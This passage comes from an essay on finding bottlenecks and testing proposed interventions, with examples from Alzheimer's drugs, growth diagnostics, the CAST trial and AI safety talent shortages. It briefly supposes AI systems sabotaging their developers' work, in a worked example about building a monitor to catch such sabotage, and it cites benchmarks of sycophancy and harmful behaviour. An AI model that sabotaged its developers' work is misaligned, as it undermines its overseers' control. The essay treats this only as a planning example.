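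In April 2026 the medical research organisation Cochrane pooled the 17 antibody trials, with 20,342 participants in total. *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* calls the drugs' effect on thinking and dementia severity trivial. On a standard test of thinking, treated patients scored 0.11 standard deviations better. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated patient would do better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a drug with no effect. Brain swelling appeared in 119 of every 1,000 treated patients and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, though many studies did not separate swelling that caused symptoms from swelling visible only on a scan. The reviewers recommended that future research look at other mechanisms.

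Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that an average over mostly failed drugs is a poor guide to the two that worked. Bart De Strooper of University College London told journalists that the review turned progress into "statistical noise". This criticism is fair, but the approved drugs also have small effects on their own. *Anti-Amyloid Antibodies in the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, a summary of 11 earlier reviews, puts the average benefit of lecanemab and donanemab at 0.485 points. The scale is 18 points long, according to *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026). Most of the estimates fell below or close to the smallest difference that doctors consider meaningful.

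The benefit could grow with time. Eisai and Biogen's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (2026) reports that patients who took lecanemab for five years ended up 2.05 points better than patients in an outside study of the disease's normal course. However, the companies sell the drug, and this comparison was not randomised. Only 351 of the 898 patients who began the trial on lecanemab completed five years of treatment, and those who were doing badly may have been more likely to stop.

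Treatment may also come too late. If amyloid starts the disease but other processes keep it going, clearing amyloid after symptoms appear will help only a little. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, a trial that tests whether treatment can delay the disease in people who have no symptoms yet. A clear success would suggest that amyloid was the right target but treatment had come too late, while a clear failure would make it much harder to keep believing that amyloid is a strong lever.

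Alzheimer's researchers have meanwhile turned to a wider range of targets. ADDF's *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026), a statement from a charity that funds Alzheimer's drugs, reports that nearly three-quarters of the 158 drugs in trials aim at something other than amyloid or tau, the other main protein involved. Diranersen, which lowers tau, shows why early results need caution. Patients on the lowest dose declined 38 per cent less over about two years than those who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points. But the trial missed its main goal, and the lowest dose appeared to work best, whereas researchers usually expect an effective drug to work better at higher doses.

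### Genetic evidence as a way to choose targets

Only about 10 per cent of drug programmes that enter human trials end in approval. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether genetics could have identified the better targets. The study listed 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from programmes added to an industry database since 2000. About 7 per cent of the pairs matched a known link between a gene and a similar disease or trait.

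The main measure is relative success, which is the chance that a genetically supported pair goes from first human trials to an approved drug, divided by the same chance for an unsupported pair. It was 2.6. If the overall approval rate is 10 per cent and 7 per cent of the pairs have genetic support, the approval rate is roughly 23 per cent with support and 9 per cent without. Genetic support more than doubles the chance of approval, but about three in four supported drugs would still fail.

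The pattern makes biological sense because genetic support helped most in the middle and late stages of testing, when researchers find out whether a drug works. It also helped more when researchers were confident about which gene caused the disease. The ratio was 3.7 for a database that mainly covers single-gene diseases. The size of a gene's effect on the disease made no clear difference, so a gene with a tiny natural effect can still point to a useful drug target.

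There are two reasons for caution. First, geneticists discovered most of the supporting evidence after companies had started work on the drugs, so the study mainly shows that genetics would have helped, not that it did. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) checked whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for single-gene diseases. Second, the 2.6 figure compares drugs that companies had already decided to test, and a gene picked from a list of associations is a much weaker prospect. For type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes linked to single-gene forms of the disease. Large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020, but only one further approved drug target came from that list.

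Approval is also weak evidence that a drug's target is high-leverage. Amyloid had unusually strong genetic support and led to approved drugs, but their benefit is small. Genetics can help a company find a target that matters, but it doesn't show how much a drug acting on that target will achieve.

Few companies have made much use of this evidence. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8 per cent of the pairs in active trials, close to the 4.2 per cent among programmes that had ended. This is partly because drugs that did start from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial. The evidence may also point to proteins that are hard to target with a drug.

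### How often do tested programmes work?

Peter Rossi, an American sociologist who specialised in evaluating government programmes, gave the best-known answer. His "iron law" holds that the expected measured effect of any large social programme is zero (Rossi, 1987). His "stainless steel law" adds that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. He admitted at the time that the laws were slightly exaggerated.

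Straight Talk on Evidence, a website where a team at an American foundation reviews trials of social programmes, gives later and more systematic counts for several fields. The US Institute of Education Sciences commissioned randomised trials of 90 educational interventions that reported between 2002 and 2013, and close to 90 per cent of the interventions had weak or no positive effects. The same was true of about 75 per cent of the job and training programmes that the US Department of Labor tested between 1992 and 2013. At Google and Microsoft, 80 to 90 per cent of 13,000 tests of new products and strategies reportedly showed no significant effect.

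Low success rates also make promising early results unreliable. Suppose that 10 of 100 programmes work, and that a quick early study gives a good result for 80 per cent of the working programmes and 20 per cent of the useless ones. Then 8 working programmes and 18 useless ones will get good results, so more than two-thirds of the apparent successes are false. This may help explain why, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, larger and better trials overturn 50 to 80 per cent of positive early findings in some fields of medicine.

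Rossi later became one of the law's critics. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), he said that he had based it on his impressions and had never counted results. He no longer thought anyone should take it seriously as stated, because good evaluations had found some programmes that clearly worked. But he still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect and that most were too poorly designed to trust either way. In the *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2023) agrees that the law is somewhat overstated but says that failures far outnumber successes.

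The base rates also have weaknesses. Most trials compare a new programme with the services people already receive, so a programme may be counted as a failure because it did no better than decent existing services. A small trial can miss a real benefit. Evaluators may also test an unrepresentative set of programmes. Labaree (2024), in *Peter Rossi*, quotes another of Rossi's laws, the "zinc law", which holds that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. If that were true, untested programmes would be better on average than tested ones. But people who run a weak programme have good reason to avoid a rigorous test.

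The average programme can be worthwhile even when most programmes fail. If nine programmes achieve nothing and the tenth saves 1,000 lives, the average is 100 lives per programme. A funder who tests all ten can then expand the one that works and stop paying for the rest. Medicine has made great progress in this way. Most new treatments fail, but those that succeeded include treatments for high blood pressure and childhood leukaemia.

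### How far do these cases apply to AI safety?

People remember dramatic cases. The malaria campaign is famous partly because its promises were so large, whereas hardly anyone writes a history of a modest programme that did fairly well. Picking only well-known examples could make single-target strategies look brilliant or hopeless. Minikel and colleagues' database and the counts of government-commissioned trials are more useful here because they also include less memorable results.

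The percentages don't transfer directly to AI safety. A school programme has to improve on teaching methods that people have refined for generations, but AI safety is a young field with few established practices, so it may be easier for a new intervention to improve on them. It may also be harder to tell whether an intervention has worked. Researchers can run trials of some interventions, such as a method for catching bad behaviour in today's AI systems or a training course for new researchers, but they can't run a randomised trial of an international treaty or measure how many catastrophes it prevented.

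Medicine and development could also tolerate more failures. WHO made slow progress on smallpox for eight years before changing its methods. Alzheimer's researchers went through more than a dozen failed antibody trials before two drugs showed a benefit. People can learn in the same way from an AI safety measure that fails during a minor incident, but not if the failure is the irreversible loss of control that Todd warns of.

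## How do you find the bottleneck?

German factories could redesign equipment to do without some types of ball bearing, but they could not redesign a tank to run without fuel. A shortage of one input limits the whole less when other inputs can replace it more easily, and economists have formulas for this relationship.

### The mathematics of bottlenecks

Suppose a research group has one experienced lead and four junior researchers. If every junior needs a lead of their own, leads and juniors are strict complements, and the group gets no more done than one lead and one junior would. In symbols, output *Y* is the smallest of the inputs, measured so that each unit of output takes one unit of every input:

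Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Only the scarcest input pays. A second lead would double the group's output, while a fifth junior would add nothing.

If leads and juniors can do each other's work equally well, they are perfect substitutes, and output is a weighted sum:

Y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here there is no bottleneck, because another unit of an input adds the same amount however much of it the group already has.

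Most real cases lie somewhere between, and the constant-elasticity formula covers the whole range:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights *a* add up to one, and ρ, which is never more than 1, sets how easily the inputs replace one another. (The "elasticity" is 1/(1 − ρ), a standard measure of how easily users can swap inputs.) At ρ = 1 the formula becomes the weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. A little more of input *i* adds aᵢ(Y/xᵢ)^(1−ρ) per unit, so a scarce input is worth more than a plentiful one, and the gap widens as ρ falls. With equal weights, the research group's figures are:

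| How leads and juniors combine | Output now | Gain from another lead | Gain from another junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intermediate case (ρ close to 0) | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Fairly strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.6 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Strict complements (ρ → −∞) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A bottleneck is therefore a matter of degree. At ρ = −1, extra juniors still help slightly, but another lead adds 16 times as much as another junior.

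The economist Michael Kremer proposed a different model in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), for work in which every step must succeed. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its simplest form, the expected value of the product is its full value *B* multiplied by each step's chance of success:

Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

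Ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time give a 60 per cent chance of overall success. If one of the ten succeeds only half the time, the overall chance falls to 32 per cent. Raising that step to 60 per cent brings the chance up to 38 per cent, while perfecting one of the others brings it to only 33 per cent. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, but improving any step helps in this model. Under strict complements, only improving the scarcest input helps.

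Kremer's model also shows why a real improvement can look useless. If a theory of change has five steps that each succeed half the time, the whole chain works about 3 per cent of the time. Perfecting one step doubles that, but the chain still fails 94 per cent of the time. The same improvement would raise the chain's success rate far more if the other steps were reliable.

When tasks take place one after another, the relevant formula is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

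1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of experiments and 20 days of human review. Making experiments ten times faster cuts them to 8 days and the project to 28, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even instant experiments would leave 20 days of review, so faster experiments alone can't make the project more than five times faster. Brooks applied the same limit to software development.

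The bottleneck also moves. At the start, doubling the speed of experiments saves 40 days and doubling the speed of review saves 10. Once experiments are ten times faster, doubling their speed again saves only 4 days, while doubling the speed of review still saves 10. The law assumes a fixed amount of work, so the queue for review will be even longer if the team uses its faster tools to run more experiments.

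Something similar may already be happening in AI safety, where faster coding is making the time of people who can judge code scarcer. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some teams at leading AI companies said the way they worked had completely changed in three years, as AI tools took over more of the coding. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but junior engineers often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite.

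### Goldratt's five steps

Goldratt's procedure for managing a constraint has five steps. In the warehouse described earlier, it works like this:

1. *Identify the constraint.* Packed boxes pile up in front of the two computers that print shipping labels, so printing is the limit.
2. *Exploit it*, which means getting the most out of what is already there. Staff keep the computers printing through lunch and stop wasting labels on cancelled orders.
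3. *Subordinate everything else to it.* The packers slow down to the pace of printing, or spend their spare time helping with labels.
4. *Elevate it.* Only now does the company buy more printing capacity.
5. *Start again.* Packing is now the limit, and a rule that tells packers to slow down has become harmful.

The order matters because the early steps are cheap. Funders are used to buying more of whatever is scarce, which is the fourth step. An organisation short of senior researchers could start by giving some of their supervision work to research managers, who don't need to be great researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

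The first step, finding the bottleneck, is easy in a warehouse because you can see where boxes pile up. It is harder in a national economy or a research field, where there is no visible queue.

### Growth diagnostics

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed a way to find the constraint on a country's growth when nobody can see it directly. It is meant for governments that receive long lists of recommended reforms but have the political strength to carry out only a few.

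A government might be tempted to make whatever reforms it can, but removing one distortion can make another worse. Suppose a country taxes imports of both steel and cars. Cutting only the steel tariff makes the protected car industry more profitable, so it grows even further beyond its efficient size. The three economists express the general problem with an equation, which in simplified form is:

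Gain from easing constraint j = λⱼ + effects on other distortions

Here λⱼ is the *shadow price* of the constraint, meaning how much better off the country would be if the constraint eased slightly and nothing else changed. The other effects can be positive or negative, and are nearly impossible to predict. The economists therefore recommend easing the constraint with the largest λ, because its direct benefit is the most likely to outweigh any side effects. The largest distortion may not have the largest λ. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing does little harm in a country where nobody can find a profitable investment to borrow for.

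To find the constraint, investigators work down a tree of questions. They first ask whether private investment is low because projects earn too little, because investors can't keep what their projects earn, or because finance costs too much. If projects earn too little, they then ask whether the cause is poor infrastructure, a lack of skills or something else.

Hausmann and colleagues concluded, for example, that Brazil lacked savings while El Salvador lacked profitable investments, so extra savings or schooling would have done little in El Salvador. Both countries had made large reforms in the 1990s and were growing slowly, and both had low savings and little schooling, so a standard checklist would have recommended more savings and schooling for both. In Brazil, savings were expensive. The real overnight interest rate was over 30 per cent in 1998, and growth rose and fell with foreigners'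 willingness to lend. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, investment didn't rise. Educated workers earned a large premium in Brazil but a below-average one in El Salvador.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, developed the method further. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists four signs that a constraint is binding:

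- Its price is high, or would be if a market existed.
- Growth or investment changes noticeably when the constraint eases or tightens.
- People go to trouble to get around it, as when factories buy generators because the power supply is unreliable.
- Those who need the scarce input least do best.

An easy way to remember the last sign is to think of a desert, which has plenty of camels but no hippos. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies all four signs to skills and explains why a single sign can mislead. Interest rates can be low because the government caps them, even when businesses can't get loans. High pay for graduates usually suggests that graduates are scarce, but if many are also unemployed, the problem may be that their degrees are poor or that they can't reach the employers who need them. A low quantity can mislead too. Workers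 in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than other Mexicans in 2010. But a worker there needed twelve years of schooling to earn what someone elsewhere earned with six, which suggests that something besides schooling was holding the state back.

### Criticisms of the method

According to Lippolis, the economists Aghion and Durlauf objected that the method can't handle cases where both supply and demand are missing. If a country has few engineers and no firms that would employ them, engineers' pay stays low and the shortage goes unnoticed. Another economist, Rodriguez, asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. This is a good question when two constraints are almost equally tight. If output is the minimum of two inputs that stand at 50 and 52, doubling the scarcer one raises output by only 4 per cent.

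The method may also be wrong to assume that growth requires more investment. In *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, Felipe and Usui objected that countries can also grow for a time by using existing investment better, and they warned donor agencies against applying the method indiscriminately. Avinash Dixit pointed out that doctors can diagnose patients partly because they know how common each disease is, whereas economists have no such base rates for countries.

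The most damaging criticism, made in a post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, is that the method seldom yields priorities in practice because nearly any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. Santos and Hani's partial answer is that investigators should never judge a constraint in isolation. A lack of skills is the binding constraint only if skills are scarcer than the other things a business needs, so investigators can't tell whether it is by examining skills alone.

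A correct diagnosis also goes out of date. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco suggest that weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew, and may eventually have become the binding constraint. The government could not have learned this in advance from the method.

Even so, growth diagnostics can help clarify a disagreement. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, recommends using it to expose the assumptions behind rival strategies. People who want to start with a particular reform must believe certain things about the economy, and others can check those beliefs against the evidence.

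### What limits AI safety work?

People in AI safety have named at least seven bottlenecks: money, experienced research leads, engineering and operations, computing power, access to the most advanced models, people in government with technical knowledge, and political will. The four signs are harder to apply here than in an economy. Donors pay for much of the work, so salaries reflect what donors choose to offer as well as what is scarce. The field also has no agreed measure of output, so it is hard to tell whether easing a constraint helped.

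*Money.* Rejected grant applicants have reason to think money is the bottleneck, while grantmakers tend to say it isn't. The Coefficient Giving post described earlier claims that tens of billions of dollars are waiting to be given away and that there are too few advisers. *Talent Constraints* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often miss promising projects for lack of time. It also reports that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money and doesn't fund some whole categories of project. Organisations in those categories can be short of money while large sums sit unspent. Economists would call this misallocation rather than a shortage, and giving Coefficient Giving more money or staff wouldn't fix it. Counting rejected applications wouldn't show whether money is the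 bottleneck unless funders also said whether they had lacked the money, the time to assess the project or confidence in it.

*A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written in 2021 by the head of AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a different bottleneck. It said the organisation had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in the area, and attributed this to a lack of suitable people and of knowledge about what to aim for. After hundreds of hours of discussion, experienced people still didn't agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and it was hard to define research projects that would help settle such questions. If this account and the recent post are both right, the constraint has moved from finding good projects to assessing them. But they come from different people, and the earlier one covers only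 governance, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

The claim that experienced research leads are the bottleneck comes most often from groups that hire or train researchers. MATS Research concluded from its interviews that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others, even when they have the money to grow. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot, hiring managers likewise said they struggle to find people who can lead work independently.

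There are signs that this constraint is limiting the field. Employers hire only people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a bad hire would do too much damage. There also seem to be too few supervisors. If 80 per cent of the 2,000 or more people finishing fellowships in 2026 found jobs in the field, and each experienced researcher could supervise four of them, they would need at least 400 supervisors. That is a lot for a field that Todd thinks has only thousands of full-time workers.

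Other evidence is less clear. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but a shortage of supervisors may not be the reason. *Talent Constraints* reports that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for, so they may be limited by how many applicants they consider good enough. MATS says that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, so employers had enough supervisors to take on most of them, although recent cohorts and graduates of less prestigious programmes may fare worse. Some large organisations could supervise more people but have internal limits on staff numbers, which training more supervisors would not change.

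Todd argues that engineering and operations are rapidly becoming the bottleneck in technical safety research, because there are now more concrete projects to build. Operations staff handle contracts, hiring, pay and everything else an organisation needs to grow. According to *Talent Constraints*, generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Yet technical jobs typically pay better than field-building jobs, which involve running programmes and advising newcomers, so if field-builders are scarcer than researchers, employers have not raised their pay to match.

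Employers may also be searching too narrowly. The author's reply to one reader of *Talent Constraints* says that people with experience of building up a field exist outside AI safety but are very hard to find. Another reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of such experience. But MATS Research reports that AI companies fill jobs putting safety research into their products mostly from their own staff, because outsiders don't know their systems. More engineers outside the companies would not necessarily help fill those jobs.

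*Computing power and model access.* Todd says that safety researchers will need much more of both if AI systems are to do part of the research. The interviews partly support the claim about access, since putting safety measures into products can't be studied outside the leading companies. Interviewees also suggested giving fellows shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise on, which is one way around the constraint. But neither MATS nor BlueDot asked people to compare the need for computing power with the need for staff. They asked about hiring, so they naturally heard about a shortage of people.

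Todd calls the lack of people in government with technical knowledge an especially pressing bottleneck. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that people learn this mainly by working in it. *Talent Constraints* counts about 15 to 20 governance fellowships, which perhaps train several hundred people a year, and says that at least a few of them could not or did not fill their places. Supply is slow to grow because many jobs require the right citizenship, a security clearance or a home in Washington or Brussels. This evidence is consistent with a real shortage, but there is hardly any public information on what governance organisations need, and MATS interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work.

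If political will is the bottleneck, the measures that need little of it should be doing best. Voluntary promises by AI companies are an obvious example, and also a way to work around the lack of laws. However, political will is of little use unless people also know what to ask for. Todd therefore recommends working out the details of a slowdown now, so that a plan is ready if public opinion changes.

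The best-supported claims are about a shortage of people with enough experience to direct others, whether they run research, manage operations or choose grants. *Talent Constraints* reports one grantmaker's view that the field often loses more than it gains when a senior person moves into grantmaking, because other organisations need the same person. However, people in the field disagree about how senior a grantmaker must be. One former grantmaker said that his job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school. There is no reliable count of the field's workforce in 2026, or of its senior staff. *Talent Constraints* found no good estimate more recent than 2023, and warns that most of the available information comes from a few organisations.

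### Why people see different bottlenecks

In the warehouse, packers see boxes piling up and could reasonably say the company has too many, while delivery drivers see half-empty vans and could reasonably say it has too few. Both groups are seeing real problems, and the same two computers cause both.

In AI safety, people on either side of a bottleneck can report opposite problems. If grantmakers are the bottleneck, donors will see money they can't spend well, while organisations waiting for a decision will see a shortage of money. If supervisors are the bottleneck, new graduates will see too few jobs, while employers will see too few people they can hire. These reports sound contradictory, but comparing them can locate the bottleneck better than relying on either side alone, which is a good reason to ask people on both sides of a supposed bottleneck.

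People may also favour the bottleneck that their own work addresses. MATS Research trains researchers, relies on donations and recommends improvements to training programmes. Its findings may still be right, since an organisation may choose its work because it sees a real shortage. A survey of existing employers will also miss organisations that nobody managed to found and people whom employers never consider. One reader of *Talent Constraints* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

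A person's position also affects which remedies they think of. Someone who trains researchers will usually respond to a shortage by training more. Brundage, in *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, agrees that safety and security staff are spread too thinly, but adds that the number of AI companies and products needing their attention is growing even faster. Governments could therefore ease the shortage without adding safety researchers, by merging AI projects or slowing them down. He doesn't claim this would clearly be better, because merging projects might weaken useful competition or speed up AI development so much that safety staff would have even less time.

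## What tests should a proposed lever pass?

Finding a bottleneck shows where help is needed, but not that a particular intervention will work. WHO was right that mosquitoes spread malaria but expected too much of DDT. The cases so far suggest seven questions to ask before committing heavily to a proposal.

1. *Does the outcome depend on this point?* An intervention can do exactly what its designers intended and still achieve nothing, because something else limits the outcome. The best evidence is that the outcome changed when this factor changed, preferably in a randomised trial. A plausible mechanism is not enough.

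2. *Can the system route round it?* German industry regained its old output of ball bearings within about a year of the first raids. To pass, a proposer should list the substitutes, stocks and loopholes, estimate how quickly people could use each one, and show that together they would make up for only a small part of the loss. Paying someone to try to defeat the plan is a good way to find loopholes.

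3. *Can the available means move it far enough?* A push in the right place can still be too weak. The evidence to look for is an estimate of the change required, set beside the largest change that anyone has achieved with similar resources.

4. *Can someone keep up the pressure?* The Allies had to attack the oil plant at Leuna 22 times because the Germans kept repairing it. A proposal passes if its money, legal authority and political support should last longer than the problem needs to recover.

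5. *Would anyone notice failure in time?* In Sri Lanka malaria worsened for four years before the surveillance system reacted. Passing requires a measurement of the outcome itself, or of a proxy that has tracked it reliably, taken often enough to leave time to change course.

6. *Could it backfire?* If an intervention does harm, putting more effort into it does more harm. To pass, a proposer should name the most likely ways it could make things worse and check for them in a small trial. Critics with no stake in the plan should also have looked for others.

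7. *Will someone with power put it into practice before it is needed?* A safety method protects nobody while it sits in a published paper. The best evidence is a public commitment by a particular company or government, with a date and a cost that it has agreed to bear.

It makes sense to check first whether the outcome depends on what the proposed lever changes. If it doesn't, no amount of money will help, whereas more money may strengthen a lever whose effect is merely weak.

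### From a theory of change to a probability

Several of these questions concern steps that must all succeed, so a proposer can give each step a probability and multiply them. Suppose a team wants to build a monitor that catches AI systems sabotaging their developers' work. The monitor must catch sabotage by today's models, and it must still work on the next generation. A leading company must install it, the company's staff must act on its warnings, and the other leading companies must follow. The chance that all five steps succeed is:

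P(all) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A to C) × P(E given A to D)

If a plan has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a chance of 0.7 to the power of five, or about 17 per cent. People who find each step likely are often surprised that the plan will probably fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, thinks this way of estimating is so unreliable that nobody should use it. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing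 the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent. According to the entry, a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the next.

The multiplication rule is correct, but people put the wrong numbers into it. They hesitate to give any step more than about 90 per cent, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. They also forget to estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded, and they treat steps as essential when there is another way to reach the goal.

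Correlation between steps can greatly change the chance that they all succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the leading companies take sabotage seriously. If they do, each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and if they don't, each has 45 per cent. The average for each step is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is about 40 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if the steps were independent. After four successes, the fifth step has a 93 per cent chance, because the earlier successes are evidence that the companies take sabotage seriously.

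Alternative routes also raise the total. If the team has two independent plans that each have a 17 per cent chance, at least one will succeed 31 per cent of the time. But an enthusiast can abuse this correction by listing enough routes to make almost any goal look likely. Ten independent routes at 17 per cent would give an 84 per cent chance of success, but if all ten would fail for the same reason, the true figure is still close to 17 per cent.

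A sensible precaution is to also estimate the overall chance directly from the record of similar projects, and to investigate if the two estimates are far apart. The chain is still useful when its total is unreliable, because it shows which step people disagree about most and which one they could test cheaply before paying for the rest. A project with a 17 per cent chance of success may be well worth funding if success would prevent a catastrophe and rival projects have worse odds.

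### When a proxy improves and the outcome doesn't

Sometimes the most important step in a chain is one that everyone assumes has been proved. In the 1980s, doctors knew that many people had extra heartbeats after a heart attack. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains, these can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills. So drugs that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives.

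The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, records that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The researchers gave patients the drugs, kept those who responded, and randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. So the proxy had already improved in the patients whose survival the trial compared.

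The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on either drug had died after an average of ten months (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial, with another drug, also ended early because of excess deaths, even though that drug suppressed the extra beats too.

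CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, so it doesn't show that these drugs harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Philosophers disagree about the trial's lesson. Some use it to argue that trials are better evidence than mechanisms, while *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses Holman's view that the case shows massive bias from drug company money. Either way, doctors needed to count deaths, because they could have gone on prescribing the drugs for years if they had counted only irregular heartbeats.

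AI safety researchers rarely have an outcome as clear as death to count, so they rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect safer models or simply more capable ones. They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They weighted the benchmarks to separate the models as much as possible, and the combined score captured about 71 per cent of the variation. Then they checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. In the table below, 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

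| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
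| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between benchmarks of general ability was 67.5 per cent. A company could therefore raise its scores on the top four rows just by training a larger model, and present that as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

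A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A more capable model may really be safer in some ways, and a benchmark that is useless for comparing models may still be useful for comparing methods. For example, the Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It correlates at 95.5 per cent with accuracy across chat models, so it is of little use for telling which model is better at judging its own limits. But researchers can use it to tell which of two techniques improved the same model's judgement. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, since a badly designed test can also be unrelated to capability.

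The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for newer ones. Ren and colleagues could not reliably predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so they recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks measure and report the correlation. A funder can ask for the same measurement before paying for work that will be evaluated on a benchmark.

### How safety research can speed up capabilities

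Safety research can backfire by making AI more powerful before people know how to control it. For example, training a model to give answers that people prefer also trains it to be more competent, because people prefer competent answers. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at a task. Ren and colleagues say that many of its methods are relabeled general improvements to AI. Safer systems are also easier to sell, and higher sales can attract more investment in AI.

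Critics of safety work that also advances capabilities want researchers to show *differential* progress, meaning that a method improves safety more than it improves general ability. They think this demand is reasonable because it can often be met. Ren and colleagues, for example, point to methods that make models harder to fool without necessarily making them more capable. The critics therefore think researchers take an unnecessary risk when they advance capabilities for years in order to study safety later.

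Defenders reply that people will need some way to supervise systems that outperform them, whatever the side effects. They can also argue that safety researchers add little to the commercial effort, which involves far more people by Todd's rough figures. And a safety method that makes a model much less useful is unlikely to be adopted.

The disagreement is about how much a method speeds AI up and how much an extra month of preparation is worth. Suppose a method cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but brings powerful AI forward by a month. The method is clearly worthwhile if a month of preparation would have cut the risk by 0.1 points, but it does more harm than good if that month would have cut the risk by two points. If companies would soon have discovered the method themselves, it speeds AI up by only a few weeks and so does less harm. Nobody has measured these quantities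 well, but researchers can at least report a method's effect on general ability as well as safety.

### Testing export controls on AI chips

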